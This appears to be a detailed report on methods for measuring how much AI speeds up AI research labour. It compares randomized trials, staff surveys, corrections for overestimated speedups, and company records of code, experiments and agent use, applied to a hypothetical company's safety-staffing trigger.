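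Selection effects were the most serious of the trial's problems, and the others do not all bias the result in the same direction.

| Problem | What happened | Effect on the measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The developers who expected most from AI stayed out | Too low |
| Withheld tasks | Developers kept back tasks that AI would have shortened most | Too low |
| Lower pay | METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably increased refusal and withholding | Too low |
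| Unfinished tasks | Some developers dropped tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them | Too low, if they dropped the slowest |
| Several agents at once | Developers did other work while agents ran and struggled to say how long each task took | Too low if they counted the waiting, too high if they forgot some of the checking |
| Uneven quality | Finished work differed in code quality, tests and documentation | Too low if the AI-assisted work was better, too high if it was worse |
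| Task substitution | Developers chose tasks that suited agents | Too high as a guide to value gain |

METR judged that its estimate was likely a lower bound and that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias on average. But the missing developers probably included the heaviest users of AI, and heavy use is normal at a frontier company.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to roughly estimate the size of the bias. Tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample, 12% less where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% less for the developer whom AI helped most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed, which gave an overall saving of 20%. That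 is a speedup of only 1.25, even though TFD chose the assumptions to favor a large effect. But the method can only extrapolate from tasks that developers were willing to submit, so it can't be used to estimate how many tasks they held back that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it.

This bias is dangerous for a trigger because it understates the speedup. The more AI helps, the fewer people agree to work without it and the more tasks participants withhold, so the measured speedup falls further below the true one as the true one approaches the threshold. The six months between start and publication would also be too long for Marram, whose research speedup rose from 1.5 to 2.3 between January and July.

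### How many tasks a trial needs

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. METR's first trial used 246 tasks and had an interval of +2% to +39%. Narrowing that to about +10% to +29% would have taken 984 tasks. The developers spent about 490 hours on the original tasks, so at $150 an hour, quadrupling the hours would have raised their pay from about $74,000 to almost $300,000.

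This calculation treats every task as independent, although the same 16 developers did all of them. If AI helps some developers more than others, giving these 16 more tasks would improve the estimate for them but add little information about anyone else. Suppose the effect of AI typically varies by 20% between developers. With 16 developers, that variation alone leaves an uncertainty of about 10% in either direction, however many tasks each of them does. Recruiting 64 developers would halve that uncertainty.

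If Marram's true task speedup were 2, a trial as precise as METR's first one would give an interval of about 1.7 to 2.3, again ignoring this clustering. That may be good enough for a single reading. Detecting a change is harder, because both readings contain error. Two trials of that size could not reliably detect a rise from 1.8 to 2.1, but two trials of about 1,000 tasks could.

To reach a thousand tasks every two months, each of Marram's 100 researchers would submit ten and do about five of them without AI. If a task takes two hours by hand and one hour with AI, doing 500 tasks by hand would take 500 extra hours, or about 1.5% of the researchers' time over two months. Marram could spare that time, but would have difficulty getting staff to submit the work best suited to AI.

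### Designs that remain

A company can stop people from withholding tasks by choosing the tasks itself. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized trial that did this, asking people to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning and social-science papers from the original code and data. Working with an agent more than halved the time. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit unfinished, and counting those as three hours understates how long the work takes by hand.

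Fixed tasks have their own drawbacks. Someone has to write them, and nobody can do the same one twice, since the second attempt would benefit from the first. A proposal titled *we need to get serious about uplift studies* would save money by leaving out the sessions without AI. Experts would estimate once how long each task takes by hand, and engineers would then do the tasks with each new model. Fifty tasks averaging an hour would cost roughly $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. However, the speedup would then depend on a guess about the time needed without AI. For example, the proposal estimates that a simple interpreter for the programming language JavaScript would take 80 hours by hand. If the true figure were 40, the calculated speedup would be twice the real one.

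METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids both the guess and the need for anyone to work without AI. It randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

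This design suits a company that wants to measure speedup again with each new model. People will object much less to working with the previous model than to working without AI, and counting only active human time removes some of the confusion that parallel agents cause. But the design measures speedup only relative to the previous model. To find the speedup over no AI, the company has to multiply the results of successive comparisons, each of which adds error. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total for Fable 5 would be 2.7, provided that both figures held for the same kind of work. The task also favors AI, because a computer can score running time in seconds. Choosing which experiment to run can't be scored this way, and a company that tested only scoreable work would overestimate its speedup.

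METR has also considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, in which people would be more likely to follow the rules. Marram could set aside two days every two months, pay a bonus and make taking part a normal duty, so that AI enthusiasts could not opt out. Its researchers would still choose their own tasks, which keeps the work realistic, but they could put off tasks that suit agents until after the trial. Most research projects also take longer than two days, so the trial would mostly measure coding and miss the slower work of interpreting results and deciding what to do next.

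Randomizing people instead of tasks removes the temptation to withhold tasks, since each person works under one condition throughout. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial like this that Alibaba ran in August 2024. The company assigned 647 customer service workers by employee ID, gave 302 of them an AI agent for 17 days, and rolled it out to everyone the day after the trial ended. The trial covered more than 680,000 chats, enough to estimate averages precisely. Researchers finish only a few large projects a year, and some produce far more than others, so their average output is harder to estimate. If output at Marram typically varied by a factor of 1.8 from person to person, splitting all 100 researchers into two equal groups would give an interval of about 1.6 to 2.5 around a true speedup of 2.

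Half the company would also have to work without AI. At a labor speedup of 3.5, a researcher without AI loses 71% of a normal day's output, so Marram would lose about 357 researcher-days over two weeks of the trial. The loss would be smaller at lower speedups, about 167 researcher-days at 1.5. The measured speedup would also be too low, because researchers without AI would still use tools and code that their colleagues' agents had written.

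A company could instead withdraw its newest model from whole teams for a few weeks at a time, in random order, leaving them with the previous one. Each team serves as its own comparison, which reduces the effect of differences between people, and the company loses less productivity than if the teams had no AI at all. Of these designs, only this one can detect bottlenecks between colleagues, such as a queue for code review. But teams may hold back work until the model returns, which makes the model look more useful than it is.

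Loss of skill can also inflate the measured speedup. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 52 developers in which those who used AI understood less of their work, except when they used it for explanations rather than delegation. People who have delegated work to AI for a year may be slower without it than they were before they had it, and a trial would include that loss in the speedup.

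Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research could also serve as a randomized trial if each team's wait ended on a separately randomized date. A gap of two or three weeks between teams' dates would be long enough to compare how fast they write code, but not how much their research improves.

In all of these designs, participants know whether they have AI, and under a trigger they would also know that a high reading could move 30 of them off work on the next model. Someone who wanted to stay could lower the reading by working slightly slower with AI or harder without it, and random assignment doesn't prevent this. Fixed tasks leave the least room for it, especially if an outside auditor keeps the tasks secret until the day of the trial, assigns the models and pays for good results in both groups.

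## Surveying staff and correcting for the gap between belief and measurement

Most companies that want a speedup figure skip the trial and ask their staff. A survey takes each person a few minutes, nobody has to stop using a model, and the answers arrive within days. Surveys also cover models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, polled them in March and published a result on April 7 in the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety. METR took six months to publish a result from its late-2025 trial. Even Greenblatt, who criticized Anthropic's figures in his post for Redwood Research, considers careful surveys of employees, managers and leaders one of the best ways to estimate labor speedup, especially for unreleased models.

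The weakness of these surveys is that they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower.

### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. METR asked one question about task speedup and three about value gain:

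- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median task speedup was 3, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2. METR expected task speedup to be higher than the value estimates because of task substitution, and was surprised that the difference was not larger. It gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic's task speedup for the week is at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the website may be worth very little.

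The answers to the value questions are less consistent than they should be. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's value would produce half that value in one month, so answers to the months and fraction questions should agree. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between them. Answers to the copies question, which is about the parallel labor gain, should be larger than answers to the months question, but they were not clearly larger. Perhaps many respondents have a rough sense of how much AI helps and give a similar number for each question. If so, a survey can separate speed from value but can't separate one kind of labor gain from another.

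Respondents also answered one of the value questions for a year earlier and a year later. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup of 1.25 that developers in METR's trial believed they had at the time, and well above the 0.84 that METR measured. This similarity suggests that a year's hindsight does little to correct a mistaken impression, though the respondents were different people doing different work, and some may really have benefited from AI.

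Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have thought more about AI than most, or held unusual views of it. METR's own staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate, and METR's staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. METR suggests that its staff may have lowered their answers because they know about the trial, which could have brought the answers closer to the truth or made them too low. Its staff may also do work that AI helps less, or have less freedom to switch to work that it helps more. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff corrected toward the truth. If that is right, a company could improve its survey by telling respondents about the trial first. If METR's staff overcorrected, doing so could instead make respondents' answers too low.

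METR also examined the seven people who gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

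METR therefore confirmed none of the seven. Extreme answers are the most likely to contain errors, so this is weak evidence about people who answered 2, but it is a good reason to report a median or geometric mean, which a few very large answers affect much less than an ordinary average.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has asked its staff about productivity several times since 2025, and the answers have risen steeply.

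| Date | Who answered | Reported gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| February 2026 (published) | 16 staff, about Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 to 8, mean 2.5, median 2 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, about Mythos Preview | Median about 4 |
| October 2026 | Unknown number of staff, informally, about internal models | About 12 |

The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* summarizes the August 2025 survey, in which staff reported using Claude for 60% of their work. They also reported that 27% of that work would not otherwise have been done, which comes to about 16% of all their work.

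Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports gains of 30% to 700% among 16 survey respondents, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. With so few respondents, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one person answered 700%, leaving that answer out would lower the mean to about 115%. An online post, *wunan's shortform*, quotes results from another Anthropic survey, limited to heavy users of AI, with the same median (2x, or a 100% gain) but a mean above 3x.

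In the March poll, Anthropic asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless of AI. That wording should exclude projects that exist only because AI made them easy, but it still counts extra work within a project, such as a fifth version of an analysis when two would have been enough. Anthropic expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower" than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant.

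When the fourfold figure first appeared, readers could not make such judgments themselves. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published neither the question nor how long respondents had spent on it. He thought the figure was very unlikely to be right if it meant labor speedup, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic staff would put that speedup closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic later described the poll's method in more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

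Even less is public about the latest figure, which Cotra gives without the survey question or the number of respondents. Differences in wording alone can't easily explain the rise from 1.5 to 12 in 14 months, but the table doesn't show a growth rate because different groups answered different questions.

### A capability ruling that rested on 16 people

Anthropic also used the Opus 4.6 survey to decide whether the model could come close to automating research. The model had outgrown most of the company's automated tests of research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on the same 16 people. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of modest improvements to the tools around it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

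METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support such a firm conclusion. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as 16 people who each put it at 1%, although those estimates would justify very different precautions. METR also doubted that people can judge how much a model they have barely used could improve with better tools. It rated both problems as significant and the small sample as minor.

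METR had other minor objections to how Anthropic ran the survey. In the introduction, Anthropic told staff that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading above the crucial question described abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could nudge people toward a low answer. Five of the 16 respondents at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, so it would not have caught anyone who misread the question in the other direction. Anthropic concluded that the five had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it read only summaries of the conversations.

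One of the five never directly answered the crucial question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, citing its own tests and the absence of public reports that anyone had automated a key research field with the model.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked a separate group of 18 staff a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it published them without that follow-up. That is better practice, since readers can see the original answers and the company's reason for doubting them.

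A survey about whether AI can replace researchers also can't show how much AI speeds them up. METR pointed out that if AI did all the engineering and ran and analyzed the experiments while people only chose the direction, research could move far faster even though no model had replaced a researcher outright.

### Why people overestimate their speedup

Task substitution is the best-documented reason why self-reported speedups are too high. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. An engineer who had spent the whole month on the fixes could truthfully report a 48-fold speedup on that task. But the company had long put off this work and would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on it.

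However, substitution cannot explain the gap in METR's early-2025 trial, because participants listed their tasks before knowing whether they could use AI. There is less direct evidence for the other likely causes.

Waiting time is easy to forget. Suppose a developer gives a bug to an agent, reads messages for 25 minutes and then spends ten minutes checking the fix. The job took 35 minutes but may feel like ten. If it would have taken 30 minutes by hand, the developer remembers a speedup of 3, although the fix came five minutes later than it would have without AI. Whether the memory is wrong depends on what the developer did while waiting. In early 2025 most people ran one agent at a time and lost much of the waiting time. People who now run several agents can fill it with useful work, so forgotten waiting has probably become a less important cause of overestimated speedups.

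Work that takes less effort can also seem to take less time. Prompting an agent is often more pleasant than typing out repetitive code, and the participants in METR's trial who kept using the AI editor may have thought they were working faster because the work was more pleasant.

Memory of working without AI also fades. Staff who have used agents every day for a year have to compare this month's work with work they did long ago, on other projects and with less experience. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for its 2025 survey, includes questions about AI use 12 months earlier, with answers in bands 20 percentage points wide. People can probably recall roughly how much they used AI, but it is much harder to recall how long a task would have taken without it. Someone who has just received a better model may also think first of the jobs it shortened and overlook the ones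 that now delay the rest of the work.

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company checked only the favorable claims, though, so it would not have found contributions that staff had underrated.

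### Correcting a reported speedup

METR's early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that measured both what people believed about their productivity and what happened. The developers believed that they had needed 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, when they had needed 1.19 times as long. For a one-hour task, that is a belief of 48 minutes against a reality of about 71. The ratio between them gives a simple correction:

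corrected speedup = reported speedup ÷ (1.19 / 0.80) ≈ reported speedup ÷ 1.5

The correction lowers a reported labor speedup of 4 to about 2.7, which could decide whether Marram's trigger fires. With experiment compute held fixed, a labor speedup of 4 implies a research speedup of about 2.15, above Marram's threshold of 2, while a labor speedup of 2.7 implies a research speedup of only about 1.7.

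Dividing by a ratio assumes that people misjudge their time by the same proportion however much AI helps. METR instead describes the error as a gap of about 40 percentage points. Suppose people always underestimate their time with AI by 39% of the time the task takes without it. Someone who reports a speedup of 4 then believes that AI cuts a one-hour task to 15 minutes, when it actually takes about 38 minutes with AI. The true speedup is 1 / (0.25 + 0.39), or about 1.6. The difference between the two corrections grows as the reported speedup rises.

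| Reported speedup | Divided by 1.5 | With 0.39 added to the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Anthropic's staff on Opus 4.6, median) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 (METR's survey, median task speedup) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff on Mythos Preview, median) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 (Anthropic's staff in October, informally) | 8.1 | 2.1 |

The additive correction cannot hold at high speedups, because it would cap the true speedup at 2.6 even if AI finished every task instantly. For a reported speedup of 4, its result happens to match Greenblatt's guess of 1.55, but he did not derive his guess this way. Dividing by 1.5 avoids the cap, but one trial in which AI slowed people down can't show whether the ratio stays the same when AI makes them several times faster.

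The ratio is also imprecise. The trial's confidence interval puts it between about 1.3 and 1.7, so a survey answer of 4 would be corrected to between about 2.3 and 3.1. These ranges include only the uncertainty in the measured time.

The ratio may be different in 2026, in either direction. It may be smaller because large gains are easier to notice. A developer can easily mistake a 48-minute job for a 71-minute one, but not a two-hour job for a 20-hour one. METR's trial also became widely known, so some respondents have already lowered their answers, and dividing by 1.5 would correct them twice. The ratio may be larger because answers to a speed question in 2026 also contain errors from task substitution, which the trial's ratio does not include and which could be large. Fewer people can remember working without AI, and the staff of a company that sells an AI model may be more inclined to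 think well of it than the trial's open-source maintainers were.

Dividing by 1.5 is therefore a useful check on how much a decision depends on the gap, but a company should not treat the result as an estimate. If Marram's reading is above the threshold before the correction and below it afterward, the survey is not enough to decide. Marram could also ask researchers who take part in a randomized trial how much they thought AI had helped, using the same words as in its staff survey. Comparing their answers with the measured times would give a ratio for its own staff and for current models, with almost no extra work.

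### Designing a better survey

The wording of the central question matters most. METR's main advice to AI companies is to define the quantity carefully and to ask about value instead of speed. Marram needs labor speedup, which it can convert into research speedup. The months question comes close to a question about labor speedup, because it concerns the time one person would need to produce the same value. Marram could ask: "Without any AI, but with the same computing power, how many months of your own work would have matched the value of what you delivered last month?" Marram should let people enter any number, give the survey a neutral title and publish the exact text with the results. If it follows up on high answers, it should also follow up on low ones.

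METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, because they already weigh the value of AI tools against their cost. A manager can see whether a team's output mattered, which an engineer pleased with a new tool may misjudge. But managers are further from the work, and at Marram those in charge of capabilities teams have a stake in the answer because they would lose people if the trigger fired. It would be better to ask managers and engineers about the same teams and look into large disagreements.

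METR wants larger samples, while Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting AI, even if they are not typical. If answers typically differ from person to person by a factor of two, a survey of 16 people estimates the average answer to within a factor of about 1.4 either way, and a survey of 130 to within about 1.13. Going from 16 respondents to 130 is therefore worthwhile, but past that point chance differences matter less than a shared error of a factor of 1.5, which more respondents wouldn't reduce. Greenblatt's approach might reduce the shared error, but it also lets a company choose respondents whose views it already knows. Marram could survey everyone, add a few questions that test whether people understood what they were estimating, and publish the answers of those who passed alongside the others' answers.

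Asking the same people each time makes the trend more reliable than the level. If each person exaggerates by a constant factor, the factor cancels when Marram compares two surveys. A reported rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling whether the true values are 2 and 4 or 1.3 and 2.7. Marram can also check these people's forecasts. METR wants to return to its own respondents and compare their predictions with their later reports, which could show who tends to be too optimistic. Because its threshold is a level, Marram would still need occasional trials to calibrate the survey answers.

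People think harder about a question when their answer has consequences. METR asked its respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the tools' value goes to employers and partly because some people named sums larger than their salary. It suggests asking employers instead, and taking the tools away for a month with some probability. At Marram, managers might say how large a budget increase their team would need to work without AI for a month, knowing that the company would carry out a few randomly chosen offers.

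Greenblatt would prefer an outside party to run the surveys and report the results, with the same questions at every AI company. An outsider could also offer anonymity. The first item on Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire is the respondent's name. Giving a name is harmless in a study of how people use a tool, but less so when the answers could lead the company to shrink the respondent's team. The outsider would need the right to publish. Anthropic made no redactions to METR's review of its risk report, but it could have vetoed the whole review under the terms of the pilot.

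An outside surveyor would also have to watch for a change in the direction of the bias. Every correction described here assumes that people overstate their speedup, but a trigger gives some of them a reason to understate it. Suppose Marram's true labor speedup is 3.5, just enough to reach its threshold. Staff who overstate it by the usual factor of 1.5 would report about 5.2, and dividing by 1.5 would recover the true figure. If the trigger led them to report 3.5 instead, the same division would give about 2.3 and a research speedup of only 1.6, so the trigger would not fire. The surveyor would therefore need to measure the ratio again after the trigger took effect, using tasks that staff had not seen.

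## Reading records of code, experiments and agent use

A company can also look for a speedup in records it already keeps. These records don't depend on anyone's impression of how much AI helps, and many go back to before agents were useful, so a company can compare this year with 2024 without relying on memory. But they mostly count activity, and inferring faster research from more activity requires further assumptions.

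| Record | What a company can read from it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Lines and pull requests per engineer, and the share AI wrote | Whether anyone needed the code, and all work other than code |
| Experiment logs | Experiments per researcher, and the compute each one used | Whether the experiments were worth running |
| Agent logs | Running time, cost, success rates and human corrections | The value of the work, and the time people spend checking it elsewhere |
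| Time tracking and accounts | Hours by activity, and spending on staff and compute | Whether a change in hours or spending came from AI |

### Counting code at Anthropic

Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. The number began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It was 2.5 times the earlier level by the fourth quarter of that year, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times in the second. Anthropic describes this as the output of the "typical engineer", but Kwa notes that it is an average, calculated by dividing all the merged code by the number of people who contributed any in the past 12 months. A few people running dozens of agents can raise the average a lot while the median engineer's output changes much less.

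Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad their code. Anthropic cautions that line counts measure quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by spring 2026, though they did not all agree.

Counting pull requests instead of lines gives a much smaller increase. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% as staff adopted the company's coding agent. The two figures may cover different periods, so their ratio would not show how much longer each pull request has become. But a company setting a trigger could get a multiplier of 1.7 if it counted pull requests or 8 if it counted lines.

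The share of code that AI writes depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's figure of more than 80%, up from the low single digits before February 2025, covers only merged lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more because they include scripts and experimental code that nobody merges. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated a wider gap at an earlier date, with AI writing about 50% of merged lines and probably closer to 90% of code when single-use scripts are included. The 80% figure is conservative because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code, and the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically.

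A share, such as the share of code AI writes, also becomes uninformative as it nears 100%. Kwa notes that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level. Output then more than tripled, while the share had little room left to rise. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a newer share in September. At 26%, that share will take longer to run into this problem, but it depends on what Anthropic means by "leads".

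### Counting what agents do

Agent logs come closer to measuring useful work, because a company can check whether each session achieved what the user wanted. Anthropic has a copy of Claude read its staff's coding sessions and count a session as successful if the agent clearly did the job without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two or three days.

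Success rates have two weaknesses as a signal for when to shift labor to safety. Like the agent, the judge is a Claude model, so it may share the agent's blind spots. Staff also vary what they delegate, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. If engineers give a better model harder problems, the success rate can stay level or fall while the speedup grows.

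OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, which makes changes in difficulty easier to see. Its September report found that success rates generally rose from January to July, although people still had to step in on most of the longer successful tasks. The report excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those were mostly the vaguer kinds of research, the published rates are little evidence of success on that work.

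According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's figures from November show that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These rates are lower than Anthropic's 76%, but the companies group tasks differently, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better.

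The rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An average over all tasks would hide this variation, which matters because Amdahl's law implies that the weakest areas may limit the whole project. A rate of unassisted success can also understate the time saved. If an agent needs one ten-minute correction during a six-hour task, the task doesn't count as an unassisted success, but the agent still saves most of the six hours.

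OpenAI's ratio of agent running time to human working time was below 1 before June and reached 3.1 by mid-August. Running time includes agents working in parallel and the subagents they start. A trigger based on running time can fire too early if agents repeat work without making progress, or too late if a better model finishes sooner. If a new model did all the work of Marram's agents in half the time, their 300 agent-workdays a day would drop to 150 even though research was getting faster.

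Staff use agents unevenly. In August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, while one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. Total spending therefore depends heavily on a small group, and it could double because a few enthusiasts used agents more, while most people's work stayed the same.

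Experiments are a more direct sign of research activity than code or running time. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of coding agents, but the company notes that its compute also grew significantly, and more compute allows more experiments even if nobody works faster. Marram could partly correct for this by also tracking experiments per unit of compute, though that figure rises if researchers run smaller experiments.

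Some of OpenAI's evidence is harder to quantify. Researchers now post fewer questions in an internal channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. These changes suggest that agents have relieved a bottleneck. OpenAI still expects the overall pace of research to increase less than its individual metrics do, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

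### From eight times the code to a labor speedup

In July 2026 Kwa estimated the labor speedup implied by Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. A Cobb-Douglas production function then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This is the same as Ruth's value gain, but Ruth writes code eight times as fast, whereas Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code. The result depends heavily on the elasticity between code and other work when only the speed is known, and for Ruth it ranged from 1.8 to 4.5. But elasticities from 0.5 to 2 all give a labor speedup between 2.7 and 2.9 when the output is known.

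The range is so narrow because the amount of code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code easily replaces other work, researchers will have shifted time into coding. With an elasticity of 2, they would now spend 83% of their time coding instead of 50%, so part of the eightfold rise in code comes from the extra time, and they write code only 4.8 times as fast. Extra code is very valuable in this case, but AI has sped up coding less.

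If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will have shifted time away from coding. With an elasticity of 0.5, coding would take up only 17% of their time. To write eight times as much code in a third of the hours, they must code 23 times as fast. The extra code is worth less, but spending fewer hours on coding lets them do about 1.7 times as much of everything else.

| Elasticity | Speed of coding with AI | Share of time now spent coding | Labor speedup |
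|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

Kwa obtains these figures from two equations. Let *g* be the speedup in coding, β the share of time spent coding before AI, σ the elasticity, *M* the growth in code and *U* the labor speedup. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

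*U* = (β*g*^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

When σ = 1, the first equation becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. A company that knows *M* and β can choose a value for σ and solve for the other two unknowns.

The answer depends so little on σ partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of changing σ on the logarithm of *U* is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close. If its code count doubled again to 16, the same equations would give a labor speedup of 3.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.9 at σ = 2. Marram's trigger fires at about 3.5, so whether it fired would depend on σ. Time records could distinguish the two values, because researchers would spend about 10% of their time coding at σ = 0.5 and 90% at σ = 2.

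The share of time spent coding before AI matters more now. Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, but he is quite unsure of it. A share of 40% would lower the labor speedup to 2.3, and 60% would raise it to 3.5.

The eightfold figure is also evidence against the view that slow human work strictly limits everything else. If the elasticity were 0, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers could at most double their other work and would have no use for more code than that work required. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that this assumes researchers reallocate their time optimally and write no unneeded code. If they do write unneeded code, an eightfold rise is possible however tight the bottleneck.

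### Discounting the code

Anthropic's engineers may not have produced eight times as much useful code, because AI often takes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who finished tasks under both conditions wrote more lines when they could use AI, by a factor of 1.22 to 2.57 (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which reduces the eightfold rise to a factor of about 4.4 (8/1.83) and the labor speedup to about 2.1.

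He doubts that the correction should be much larger than 2. Most of Anthropic's code already came from AI when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025, so longer code can't explain most of the growth since then. That could change if researchers get so much code that they stop reading it, because nobody would notice the bloat.

AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa's example of low-stakes work is a script for a quick plot, and his example of high-stakes work is a change to a large training run. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes scripts 27 times as fast to write, it makes the important changes 3 times as fast. Under this assumption, the labor speedup falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if all lines count, and to between 1.8 and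 2.1 with the correction for verbosity.

Some code adds new functions but has hardly any value. Kwa considers that it might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. It can't be worthless if people spend their time sensibly. If someone can write a minor tool 25 times as fast as by hand and chooses it over important work, they must think the tool is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as that work for each hour it would have taken by hand.

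But researchers sometimes spend too much time coding, because working with agents can be fun or convenient or because company policy encourages it. Suppose they spend 70% of their time coding when 50% would be best. They could then produce eight times as much code while writing it only 5.7 times as fast, and they would do 40% less of everything else. With an elasticity of 1, the labor speedup would be (8 × 0.6)^0.5, or about 2.2, instead of 2.8. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI gets faster, whereas verbosity is closer to a constant factor. Wasted time could therefore also make the speedup seem to rise faster than it does.

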